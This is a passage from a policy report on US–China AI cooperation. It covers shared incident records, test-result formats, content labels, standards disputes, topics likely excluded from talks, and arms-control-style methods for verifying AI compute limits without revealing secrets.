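The record leaves out the instructions the agent received, the software flaw it used and the model's test scores. It also has no field for blame, because investigators seldom know the cause in the first hours and an official who had to name a culprit would probably wait for legal advice.

Only the description of the event, the systems involved and the type and severity of harm come from the common fields that the conference's paper suggests. The other fields are there because the recipient has to act on the notice. The field for who may see it matters because neither government is likely to use a form that commits it to publishing more than its own law does. China's 2025 rules require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, according to Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue,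 Expect Opacity*, and the United States has no comprehensive federal rule that guarantees disclosure either.

A common record would also produce better statistics. The OECD's monitor contains about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards from 2024 and about 4,600 from 2025, but it collects them from news reports, so some of the increase may come from journalists paying more attention.

### A common format for test results

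Two laboratories can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions because they ran the test differently. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a practice network on each attempt. A laboratory that lets it try once will usually report failure. A laboratory that allows ten independent attempts has about a 65 per cent chance (1 − 0.9^10) of seeing at least one success. Neither laboratory has made a mistake, but an official who sees only "failed" and "succeeded" might suspect one laboratory of lying.

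A useful format would state the model's version, the number of attempts, the time allowed, the tools and internet access it had, the language of the tasks and who marked the results. The conference's paper also distinguishes between what a model can do without safeguards and what it can still do with them on. A developer could truthfully report a low risk with safeguards on even if the model's abilities without them were alarming, and anyone who removed the safeguards from an open model would have access to those abilities.

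A laboratory can fill in such a form without revealing the test questions, which is one reason Bucknall and colleagues see little risk in shared protocols. The agreement would also be easy to write. But it would only make honest reports comparable. It would do nothing about dishonest ones, and a tester could fill in the form perfectly after running a poor test.

### Labels for AI-generated content

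Labels for AI-generated content look like the easiest standard to agree on, since China and the EU both already require them by law. China's rules of March 2025 require visible or audible labels on many kinds of AI-generated content, and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark such content in a machine-readable form and requires users of the technology to disclose deepfakes. American companies have developed an industry standard that attaches a signed history to a picture or video. Engineers could probably make software that reads all three kinds of label.

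The dispute would be over what the hidden label contains. A Chinese label identifies the company that provided the service and gives the content a reference number, which could help the police trace a fraudster or a dissident. A shared label could record only that AI made or altered the file and the type of tool used. Each country could then add its own fields, and foreign software could ignore them.

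Content labels would do less good than an incident record, because they mostly help to identify content from people who aren't trying to deceive anyone. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, somebody circulated a deepfake video in which a candidate, Catherine Connolly, appeared to withdraw. A forger like that would remove the label, often just by making a screen recording.

### Do governments use standards to gain an advantage?

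A company whose method becomes the standard has its products ready first and may collect patent fees from competitors. Western officials worry that China also uses standards to spread its way of governing. Their main example is "New IP", a redesign of the Internet Protocol that Huawei and Chinese partners proposed in 2019 at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The Internet Protocol is the set of rules by which computers address and deliver data. Huawei argued that the existing rules didn't make data delivery predictable enough for uses such as remote surgery. Critics feared that the new design would make it easier for governments to identify users and cut them off.

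They also objected to Huawei taking the proposal to the ITU, which would have moved the decision to a body where governments vote. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) maintains the Internet Protocol. Anyone may take part in the IETF, and its engineers decide by rough consensus. The ITU's members did not adopt the proposal.

Chinese delegates can also face pressure at home. In 2016 companies were choosing error-correction codes for 5G, and Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, at first supported a method that the American company Qualcomm favoured over Huawei's. When the Chinese public found out two years later, they were so angry that Lenovo's founder publicly defended the company's patriotism. Other Chinese companies will have learned that siding with a foreign company over a Chinese one can provoke this reaction. But the outcome in 2016 was an ordinary engineering compromise, in which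 the Qualcomm-backed method carries the data and Huawei's carries the control signals.

Most of what China does in standards bodies looks more like the compromise than like New IP. In 2021 its government set a target of converting at least 85 per cent of international standards into Chinese ones, which would make little sense if it wanted to replace the international system. In July 2026 engineers at the state company China Mobile submitted a draft, *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026), to the IETF, the body that New IP had bypassed. The draft, which may never be adopted, proposes 55 measures for testing the security of AI agents.

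The US government also appears to consider the meetings worth attending. After it put Huawei on the Entity List, some American companies stayed away from standards meetings for fear of breaking the law, which left Huawei with fewer opponents. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Biden administration created exemptions so that American companies could work with Chinese ones on standards.

China also has complaints. In 2022 the EU changed its rules so that only national standards institutes make the key decisions when a European standards body works on a Commission request. This reduced the influence of foreign companies, including Huawei, in the European telecoms body where they had been full members. The EU wanted to protect its own interests, as Western officials accuse China of doing.

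Trade law makes these arguments more serious. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments must base their technical rules on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. A national rule that follows an international standard also gets the benefit of the doubt if another country challenges it. A voluntary standard can therefore influence laws in countries that had little part in writing it. The agreement covers goods, so it matters more for robots and medical devices than for online chatbots.

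The next dispute may be over how AI agents identify themselves and communicate. China launched an initiative for international standards on the subject in July 2026, according to HK01's *2026世界人工智能大會｜管住「智能體」 大會尋治理之路* (2026), and OhmyNews reports that China already has a national document on agent identity. A country whose companies have already built to one design has a reason to want everyone else to use it. Standards for incident records are less likely to cause this kind of dispute because a reporting form doesn't generate patent fees.

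### Would Washington accept them?

President Trump's objection to global AI regulation only partly applies to voluntary standards, because no government has to sign anything and American companies help write them. Siddiqui and colleagues list American involvement in international standards among the policies that have continued across administrations. They also note that the Trump administration avoids the word "safety". A text on "measurement" or "incident records" would have a better chance than the same text with "AI safety" in its title.

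A voluntary incident record could still become mandatory. The EU could write it into law, and China could make it a mandatory national standard. An American company that sells in both places would then have to use it, even if the US government objected. If American officials stayed out, others would write the form without them, so they would do better to take part and keep it short.

Officials from both countries also don't need to wait three years for a vote in SC 42. They could try out a one-page record when they test their new incident channel, find out which fields people misunderstand, and then offer it to the committee as a draft. If Washington later lost interest, the engineers in the committee could continue working on it.

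## Which subjects are likely to stay off the agenda?

A one-page incident record is easy to discuss partly because it doesn't cover chips, weapons or censorship. If American and Chinese officials want to discuss more than such a record, they will have to decide which subjects to leave out. The Oxford Martin School's study of their options is the most systematic, but it is more useful for finding common ground than for explaining what to exclude.

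### What the Oxford study found

The study has two versions. Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues' *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) is for policymakers, while the later conference paper by Siddiqui and colleagues explains the method. The researchers used categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, to record the risks and proposals for governing AI in each of the 44 documents. They then judged how closely the American and Chinese documents matched. As well as transparency, they found common ground on making AI systems reliable, consulting many kinds of organisations, and using AI itself to improve safety.

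For the policy version, the researchers left out topics they considered too sensitive or too closely linked to existing disputes. Their summary doesn't name these topics or explain how they chose them. Comparing documents can't establish which topics belong in this group, because two governments can want the same thing and fight over it, as they do with advanced chips.

The policy version makes four recommendations. Governments should discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep those capabilities from non-state actors, such as terrorists. Governments and companies should explore standards for reliability and for adversarial testing, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Industry groups should admit Chinese companies or hold separate talks with them, especially about content provenance, the record of where a picture or text came from. Participants in unofficial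 talks should discuss newer ideas.

The advice to governments has held up best. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent as saying after the May 2026 summit that the two countries would set up a protocol to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". His later plan to exchange testing practices also fits that advice.

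The advice to industry looks worse now than when it was given. About 150 organisations in 15 countries have joined Anthropic's project to repair software using Mythos. The company included no Chinese institutions at the start, and its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, adds that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned Claude internally. Xiao still thinks the two countries could make their watermarks and provenance labels work together, though governments might have to arrange it.

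### Subjects that are secret

American companies guard the weights of their best models because anyone who has them can run the model. After the September summit, President Trump ruled out sharing more. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News. Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their models, so Beijing has less to hide, but it wants the companies to remain free to publish. MacCarthy and Schonander expect Beijing to see any American pressure on open models as a way to hold back Chinese companies. Training methods are sensitive for both countries, since a company can publish a model's weights without explaining how it trained the model.

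The questions and data in weapons-related tests are also secret, but the threats they test for are not. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* reports a poll that rated twelve possible topics for official talks on feasibility and value. The respondents were seven former US officials who had taken part in talks with China and six people from unofficial talks or AI safety. The topics with the best combined scores were AI-assisted chemical, biological and nuclear threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors, and nuclear risk.

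The poll supports the Oxford recommendations less than it seems to, because Kimmel, a former US diplomat, took some of its topics from the Oxford paper. The former officials were more pessimistic than the other group. They thought progress was more likely than not on only two topics, nuclear risk and using new models to repair open-source software.

Offensive hacking is harder to discuss because both governments do it. During Xi's state visit to Washington in 2015, the two countries agreed that neither government would knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its companies. Kimmel calls the agreement short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusts the other to judge "intent". Xiao suggests voluntary lists of AI-assisted attacks that are unacceptable and kinds of infrastructure that are protected. A government could list hospitals without revealing how its hackers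 work, but it would probably hesitate to list anything it might want to attack in a war.

The same secrecy limits talks about military AI. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, said that the Chinese military wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its enemies do. To agree on which decisions must stay with people, each military would have to reveal something about how fast it plans to act and what it leaves to machines. The understanding that Bessent announced after Shenzhen was general enough to avoid this problem, and no written statement from the summit includes it.

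China has also declined to sign an American declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 other governments support, according to the website China-US Focus. Kimmel thinks Beijing is reluctant to offer the transparency that arms control needs, and would rather catch up with the United States in nuclear weapons than negotiate while it is behind. Chinese scholars have tended to favour other subjects. In *中美人工智能对话可以谈些什么*, an essay published in translation by CSIS, Tsinghua University researchers expect more from talks about using AI against crime and terrorism than from talks about defence.

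### Subjects that are politically toxic

Discussing some subjects would reveal few secrets but would do an official serious political harm at home. Chinese hospitals and banks could use the latest American models to find and fix flaws in their own software, which might also make an international cyber crisis less likely. But Paul Triolo calls such access "politically radioactive" in Washington.

Surveillance and human rights are likely to stay off the agenda because they are politically toxic in both Washington and Beijing. An American official who helped Chinese engineers make facial recognition more reliable would face questions in Congress about Xinjiang. If the official raised Xinjiang with the Chinese side, they would reply that it was an internal matter. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) lists human rights, along with Taiwan, trade and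 Chinese investment, as possible sources of pressure from Congress. The two governments also disagree on principle. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) finds that American and Chinese policy statements differ on which values AI rules should reflect.

Kimmel expects that the two sides will never agree on censorship. China requires chatbots to respect "core socialist values", and American officials could not impose a similar political test because the US constitution protects political speech. Censorship can also come up through a less contentious subject, such as Xiao's proposal for coordinated responses to AI-generated disinformation. Both governments would want to stop a fake video that started a run on a bank, but if the video mocked Xi Jinping, Beijing might call it disinformation and Washington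 might call it satire.

Taiwan can disrupt AI talks even if nobody proposes it as a topic. China claims the island as its territory, the United States sells it weapons, and Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips. It is also the most likely place for American and Chinese forces to fight. A practice message about an autonomous drone straying off course in the Taiwan Strait would therefore test the incident channel realistically, but it would probably be unacceptable. Officials could instead rehearse most of the same steps with an invented accident in a hospital.

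### Chips as something to trade

Advanced chips are different because China wants to discuss them. According to Geopolitechs, most Chinese experts who followed the first official AI dialogue cared more about China's right to develop AI, and about how far American export controls would go, than about the risks that worried Americans. Beijing says the controls unjustly suppress its high-tech industries, while Washington says they keep powerful chips from the Chinese military. Washington also wants to protect its lead.

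American negotiators have mostly kept the best chips out of the talks. After meeting Xi in October 2025, Trump said they had discussed semiconductors but added, "We're not talking about the Blackwell," referring to Nvidia's most advanced line, according to Evertiq's *Trump-Xi meeting leaves Nvidia Blackwell chips off the table* (2025). Negotiators meeting in New York in September 2026 did not discuss controls on AI chips or chip-making machines, according to a Reuters report cited in Infostart's *Az AI-biztonságról is egyeztetett Kína és Amerika a csütörtöki Trump–Hszi csúcs előtt* (2026).

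China has discouraged its companies from buying some of the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, and Bessent says they have ordered few H200s, the best chip they may buy with a licence. Beijing may therefore care more about ending the restrictions in general than about any particular chip. Rented computing power is one reason. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected rented data centres abroad to provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

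China can also offer relief from its own export controls. On 24 November it extended the suspension of its export ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that Beijing was being patient but still had "many options". MacCarthy and Schonander reject another possible trade, in which Washington would allow better chips if Beijing restricted its open models. A safety rule that China accepted in return for chips would probably last only until Washington next changed its chip rules.

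### Nuclear command and the pace of AI

Few subjects are more secret than how a country would launch its nuclear weapons, yet nuclear command produced one of the earliest agreements on AI. MacCarthy and Schonander argue convincingly that both governments already intended to keep humans in charge, so they only had to negotiate when and where to say so, and neither had to describe its command system. Governments can apparently discuss a secret subject if they agree on a general rule that both already follow. The same secrecy helps explain why the 2024 statement led no further, since any rule about AI in early-warning systems would require both governments to say more about those systems.

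Limits on the pace of AI development have the opposite problem. They are easy to discuss without revealing secrets. Several American AI companies called for a slowdown in September, and Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development. Kimmel describes a more detailed proposal, Plan A, under which the two countries would declare their computing power and pause AI training by 2029.

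Neither government wants a pause. Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and Beijing may see a pause as a covert way to contain China. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), Bessent calls the lead of American AI companies "our shield" against foreign AI. That is a good argument against the United States pausing alone, but a much weaker one against a joint pause, which would also slow the Chinese models the shield is supposed to stop. Bessent could reply that Washington would not know whether China had really paused.

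Chris McGuire has suggested a milder version, with some limits on Chinese development and modest limits on American capabilities. MacCarthy and Schonander think even this is too ambitious for now. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

### Do narrow agendas survive a crisis?

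MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they handle a few technical risks. Neither side would change its behaviour in return for a concession, so neither could accuse the other of breaking a bargain. They blame the failure in Geneva partly on the United States sending technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials.

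Events in November 2026 give the narrow approach some support. The presidents still met in Shenzhen three days after the new American chip rule and, according to the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI. But Xi had other reasons to keep relations calm, including the trade truce and a Communist Party congress in 2027. The AI talks are also barely separate from the trade dispute, since the trade teams run both. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reports in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the two sides set the next AI session for 27 November.

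Older cases are less encouraging. When Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended climate talks with the United States along with military and police talks, even though climate change had nothing to do with Taiwan and both China and the United States had an interest in dealing with it. Kimmel also cites major cutbacks in contact after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese jet in 2001. In 2023, during the dispute over a Chinese balloon above the United States, the American defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

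A narrow agenda can keep officials from arguing about chips during a meeting, but a government can still cancel the meeting to punish the other side.

Xiao suggests that the two governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Many American supporters of the talks prefer to handle export controls separately, but that arrangement suits the country imposing them, because Chinese officials would have to discuss safety calmly with a government that had tightened its chip rules the same week.

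Critics also worry about what narrow agendas leave out. Liao predicts that AI errors will keep killing people until a catastrophe forces governments to think again, and wants experts to work out now how such an error could start or widen a war. Xiao considers child protection and jobs among the easiest subjects for the two governments, but they could discuss those for years without making a war any less likely.

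Another criticism is that the talks might replace restraint. Kimmel acknowledges that both governments may want to talk and do nothing, because a dialogue gives them something to announce at a summit, makes them look responsible and delays binding rules. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models and follow up, the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process".

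There is little sign that the talks have displaced any restraint so far, since neither government was offering to slow down before they began. That risk would grow if officials started citing the talks as a reason not to regulate AI at home. MacCarthy and Schonander leave room for red lines and limits on releasing models once the talks have restored some trust, but they set no date for this. The critics will have a much stronger case if the two governments are still only comparing test procedures in 2028.

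## How can a promise be checked without giving away secrets?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training, each would want evidence that the other was complying. The most convincing evidence would come from letting foreign inspectors read the training software and its logs, which are among AI companies' most closely guarded secrets. Even so, Bucknall and colleagues consider research on verification one of the safer subjects for rivals to share. Washington and Moscow faced a similar conflict between verification and secrecy over nuclear tests and military aircraft.

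### Measuring each other's bombs

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The US and Soviet governments said they were observing the limit from 1976, although the US Senate had not approved the treaty. Each side estimated the size of the other's tests from seismic waves, the vibrations an explosion sends through the ground.

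The strength of these waves depends on the rock as well as the bomb. The hot rock deep under the Nevada test site absorbs more of the vibration than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. *The Politics of Verification* (Van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska that came out at 300 kilotons when analysts applied the Nevada formula. The Americans knew they had to correct for the rock, but they used only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. Some Soviet tests therefore looked too big, and from 1981 to 1990 American officials accused Moscow of "likely" violations.

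The treaty tried to remedy this by requiring an exchange of data about past tests, but only on ratification. Some senators would not ratify because they doubted the measurements, which stayed poor without that data.

Scientists outside government helped end this deadlock. In the mid-1980s the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up their own monitoring stations near the test sites, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Joint Verification Experiments*. In December 1987 the two governments agreed to measure a nuclear explosion at each other's sites, an exercise called the Joint Verification Experiment.

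Washington wanted to use a method called CORRTEX. Engineers drill a second hole about 11 metres from the one that holds the bomb and lower an electrical cable into it. When the bomb goes off, the shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments on the surface record how fast it shortens. Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, explains in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that this close to a nuclear explosion, the speed of the shock wave depends on the bomb's explosive power. Engineers can therefore calculate the power from the speed.

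Soviet scientists came to Nevada for the first test, on 17 August 1988, and Americans went to Kazakhstan for the second, on 14 September. In Nevada, CORRTEX measured the American bomb at roughly 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. Soviet seismic instruments, the kind Washington considered unreliable, measured it at 140. The State Department said the test had complied with the treaty, and the chief American negotiator said neither side had a problem with it. The two governments had agreed in the 1970s that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations.

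The experiment led to a new protocol to the treaty, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974). Each side could now measure any test by the other that was planned to exceed 50 kilotons. The protocol also restricted what the visitors could learn. They could put only agreed equipment in the measuring hole, including no more than six sensing cables, and the hosts could watch them install it. If the visitors recorded digital data, they had to describe the format and the computer program so that the hosts could read it too. The visitors could work out the bomb's power from the speed of the shock wave through the rock, but they learned little about its design.

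The Senate approved the treaty by 98 votes to 0 in September 1990, and it took effect that December. Soviet teams monitored two more American tests. American teams never monitored another Soviet test, because Moscow stopped testing in 1991.

Van der Vink and Paine are much less impressed by CORRTEX. They argue that seismic stations inside the Soviet Union would have been about as accurate once calibrated. CORRTEX also needs a hole drilled in advance, so it can't detect a secret test. They think this limitation appealed to some American officials, because years of work on measuring legal tests would delay a complete ban. Among other evidence, they cite a former Pentagon official who described this reasoning soon after he left office. A government that wants to avoid an AI agreement could similarly keep asking for better verification.

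The experiment also introduced the two countries' weapons scientists to each other. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought meeting American nuclear physicists was the experiment's main result, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

### Cameras that see only so much

The Open Skies Treaty, which took effect in 2002, applied a similar principle to aerial photography by fixing the cameras' resolution. At the right resolution, a picture can show tanks gathering near a border but not the details of their equipment.

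A member of the Open Skies Treaty that wanted to use a new sensor had to demonstrate it to the other members and get their unanimous approval. In 2018 the United States blocked Russia's new digital cameras, which delayed that year's flights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Open Skies Treaty* (2020). The United States dropped its objection later that year, and flights resumed in 2019. The rule protected members from unexpectedly powerful cameras, but it also let any member stop the flights.

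The worst disputes were about where the planes could fly and who would see the photographs. The United States complained that Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres, and kept aircraft away from its border with two breakaway regions of Georgia. It also alleged that Russia was using the photographs to choose infrastructure targets in the United States and Europe, according to the Arms Control Association.

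The United States left the Treaty on Open Skies in November 2020. Russia then wanted the remaining members to promise in writing not to pass photographs of its territory to the Americans. Sixteen European states rejected this ultimatum but were willing to keep talking, and Russia left in December 2021. Graef notes in *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* that 32 members remained, but that almost a third of all flights had been over Russia and its ally Belarus.

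An AI agreement would need a rule about who receives inspection results. China might let American inspectors count the chips in a data centre if it knew what they would write down. It would be much less willing if they could pass their notes to the Commerce Department, which decides what chips China may buy.

### Four ways to check a claim about AI

In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check whether countries were obeying a ban on certain AI research, and says some are not ready to use. Such a ban would go far beyond anything Washington and Beijing have discussed, but several of the methods could also help check a more modest promise.

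#### Inspecting declared data centres

A government would begin by giving the other side a list of its large data centres and the chips in each. Inspectors would visit, count some of the racks, compare serial numbers with the list and check that the electricity supply roughly matched the number of chips. This would show that the chips were there on the day of the visit, but it would reveal little about how they were used the rest of the time.

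Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors might also learn about the hardware's weaknesses or the building's security systems. The hosts could reduce this risk by agreeing on a route with the inspectors and allowing only approved equipment, as under the nuclear protocol.

Inspection is the most mature of the four methods, because it needs trained people more than new technology. The US nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Inspecting a rival is harder. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the other member may not refuse, but Scher notes that no country has ever demanded one.

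#### Chips that sign a record of their use

Between visits, each chip could record how much work it does and digitally sign each record. To sign a record, the chip uses a private key that nobody can read to attach a code to it. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the record came from that chip and that nobody has altered it since.

A signed record could prove that a chip had done 10^21 operations in a month, if the counter was accurate and nobody had tampered with it. It would also reveal when a company was using its chips heavily, and a competitor might infer that a new model was coming. A monthly total for the whole site would reveal less than an hourly record for each chip.

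Signatures are an old and reliable technology, but it is much harder to build a counter that stays accurate when its owner has a reason to falsify it. In 2025 Bucknall and colleagues called methods for checking the use of AI chips "nascent" and thought these methods would need protection against physical tampering, or a second check such as inspecting some chip shipments. In 2026 this is probably still the least mature of the four methods.

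#### Fingerprints lodged in advance

A company can also commit itself to a document without showing it to anyone. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, like a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one.

Suppose a company finishes a training log in March. It adds a long random number to the file and sends the file's fingerprint to the other government. If a dispute arises in November, the company hands over the file and the other government calculates the fingerprint again. A match proves the company wrote the log by March and hasn't changed it since.

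Until then, the other government learns almost nothing about the contents. The random number prevents guessing. If the file contained only "10,000 chips", somebody could calculate the fingerprint for every plausible number of chips and look for the match.

A fingerprint makes spot checks possible, though it doesn't show that the log was true. Say the company lodges fingerprints for 100 daily logs, five of them false, and an inspector picks ten to open. The inspector has about a 42 per cent chance of picking at least one false log, which rises to 68 per cent with 20 logs. The company can't rewrite the logs once it knows which ones the inspector wants, and the other 80 or 90 stay secret. The inspector would still need something to compare the logs with, such as signed records from the chips.

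The mathematics is mature and in everyday use, but governments would still have to agree on what a log must contain and when an inspector may open one.

#### Audits in a sealed environment

In a sealed audit, a company loads its secret model and testers load their test onto an isolated computer that both sides have examined together. The computer runs the test, gives an agreed answer such as "below the limit", and then erases everything else. The company doesn't have to hand over its model, and the testers don't have to publish their questions.

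The answer applies only to the model that the company loaded, which might not be the one it sells. To guard against this, the company could lodge a fingerprint of its model's weights beforehand, and the sealed computer could confirm that the loaded weights match it.

Even a yes-or-no answer reveals some information. Ten such answers can identify one number out of 1,024, so a tester who could keep asking whether a score was above some level would soon know the score. The two sides would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance, as the Open Skies members agreed on the resolution of their cameras.

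Bucknall and colleagues distinguish checking a claim from investigating a model. If a company says it trained a model on a particular dataset, an auditor can try to confirm that. An investigation would instead find out from scratch what data the company used, and might uncover things neither side expected.

The parts exist, but the whole system isn't ready for use between rivals. Cloud companies already sell isolated computing to customers who don't want the operator to see their data, but those customers trust the company that made the chips. Scher describes a version in which an AI model reads a company's code and reports only whether the code breaks the rules. Inspectors would need to know that every required review took place and that nobody could trick the model.

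### What could 10,000 chips prove?

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers. The chips run for 30 days, or 2.592 million seconds. The most they could possibly do is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 operations

Chips rarely run at full speed because they spend a lot of time waiting for data. At 40 per cent of full speed, the total is about 1.04 × 10^25.

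The upper figure is useful because it doesn't depend on the state's account of how it used the chips. If the inspectors have correctly identified the number and type of chips, the site can't have exceeded 2.6 × 10^25 operations that month. The lower figure is only as reliable as the usage records used to calculate it.

| Claim about the month | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| The site did no more than 2.6 × 10^25 operations | The number and speed of the chips |
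| No training run there used more than 2 × 10^25 | Records showing average use below 77 per cent |
| The site did about 1.04 × 10^25 | Accurate usage records |
| The chips were doing medical research | An audit of the programs, because the total can't show it |
| The state trained no AI anywhere else | Nothing at this site |

Even the upper figure depends on definitions. Many chips can do about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the declaration has to specify which format it uses. It also has to cover the whole of a long training run, because over three months the same chips could do up to 7.8 × 10^25 operations.

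A limit close to the measured value would cause the same trouble as the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests did. If an agreement capped a month's computing at 10^25 operations and a site's counter recorded 1.04 × 10^25, the site might have deliberately broken the limit, or the counter might be inaccurate. The other government would probably suspect a deliberate breach. Negotiators would do better to decide beforehand how large an error they would tolerate, and to test the counters on computing work of a known size.

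A declaration also gives no information about chips that the state has left out. Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and electricity demand, but small ones are not. According to research that Scher cites, the developers of about half of the improvements behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, or around 10^21 operations. An error of 1 per cent in this site's total would equal about 100 such experiments. Governments can therefore limit very large training runs by counting operations, but they can't use the count to learn what each other's researchers are discovering.

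To detect secret projects, Scher relies on older methods such as spying, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers. Governments already do some of this without permission. In the nuclear test treaty, each side promised not to interfere with the other's lawful monitoring from a distance. The United States and China could make a similar promise about satellites that photograph data centres.

The purpose of the work is also hard to check, because the same chips can run a weather forecast, a chatbot or a weapons simulation. Nuclear negotiators had a comparable problem with the Soviet Union's "peaceful" explosions, which it used for digging and for putting out oil-well fires. Nobody could tell from the blast what the bomb was for, so the negotiators classified explosions by location. Any explosion at a declared test site counted as a weapons test, and any explosion elsewhere counted as peaceful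 and came under a separate treaty with its own limits. An AI agreement could similarly apply its limit to all the work at a declared site, whatever the owner said it was for. That would be easier to check, but it would also restrict some harmless research.

### Who would build the tools?

Chinese officials would have little trust in a chip counter made entirely in the United States. They would wonder whether it sent data back to the United States, or whether its count was biased in America's favor. American officials would have the same doubts about a Chinese counter.

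Bucknall and colleagues argue that developing the tools together would make both sides more willing to trust the results. Engineers who had helped choose the method and write and test the software could tell their own government how it worked. Bucknall and colleagues recommend starting as deep in the system as possible, since software that both sides trust is of little use on a chip that only one of them trusts. The Joint Verification Experiment offers some precedent. Mayhew (2021) writes in *Back to the Future* that American and Soviet scientists designed its instruments together. The Soviet scientists also had their own method similar to CORRTEX, so they could judge the American one from experience.

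Jointly built tools could still contain a hidden backdoor that fakes compliance, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing them in the open, with published designs and large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. An engineer in Brazil or India could then examine the software, and neither government would have to rely on the other's assurances.

Open design can't remove the danger completely. Careful readers sometimes miss serious flaws in public software for years, and a published design doesn't prove that the device in the data centre matches it. Each side could bring several identical devices and let the other choose which to install and which to take apart. They could also build separate counters from the same public design and run both. If the results differed, both sides would at least know that something was wrong.

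A trial could test all this before any treaty depended on it. Each country could set aside a small group of chips, run a program of a known size on them, and let both teams measure it. They could use a harmless program that both had already published, so neither would have to reveal a model. The first results might be as awkward as those in Nevada, but it would be better to discover a faulty counter in a trial than during a dispute about cheating.

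## How can trust be rebuilt after it has been broken?

Two teams that count the same chips with separate instruments don't have to trust each other, because each can check the other's count against its own. Most joint work doesn't allow this kind of check. For example, a laboratory that shares an unfinished method can't see what its partner does with it afterwards, so it has to decide whether to trust the partner.

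That opinion can rest on motives or on incentives. A government trusts a rival's motives if it believes the rival would keep a promise even when breaking it would benefit the rival. It relies on incentives and checks if it thinks the rival would gain little by cheating or couldn't hide it for long. Russell Hardin, a political theorist, placed trust somewhere between the two. China Observers' *The EU and China at 50* (2025) cites his view that people trust someone who has an interest in taking their interests seriously, usually because both sides want the relationship to last.

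Chinese and European officials seem to mean different things by "trust". Long Jing of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, writing in di Carlo's collection *EU–China relations at a crossroads, Vol. IV* (2025), says that Europeans base trust on shared values, while for the Chinese it means that each side understands the other's core interests and avoids seriously harming them. According to Long, Europe lost trust mainly over China's position on the war in Ukraine, and China lost it because Europe followed the American policy of containment.

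If Long is right, no joint project can give Europe what it is asking for, since a laboratory in Shanghai can't change China's political values. Long proposes a more modest aim, that each side can accurately predict the other's choices. A European view in China Observers partly agrees. It attributes European doubts to values, but also to uncertainty about whether China keeps to rules and agreements. A partner can demonstrate in a project that it keeps to them.

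Governments can start to repair trust by adding checks on each other's conduct, before they resolve doubts about motives. When the EU concluded during the Brexit talks that Britain had broken its trust, it kept negotiating but demanded more oversight and stronger means of retaliation, according to China Observers. Governments can also keep working together on one subject after losing trust on another. The EU and China held their high-level climate dialogue every year from 2021 to 2025, despite sanctions and a dispute over tariffs on Chinese electric cars.

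### Osgood's small steps

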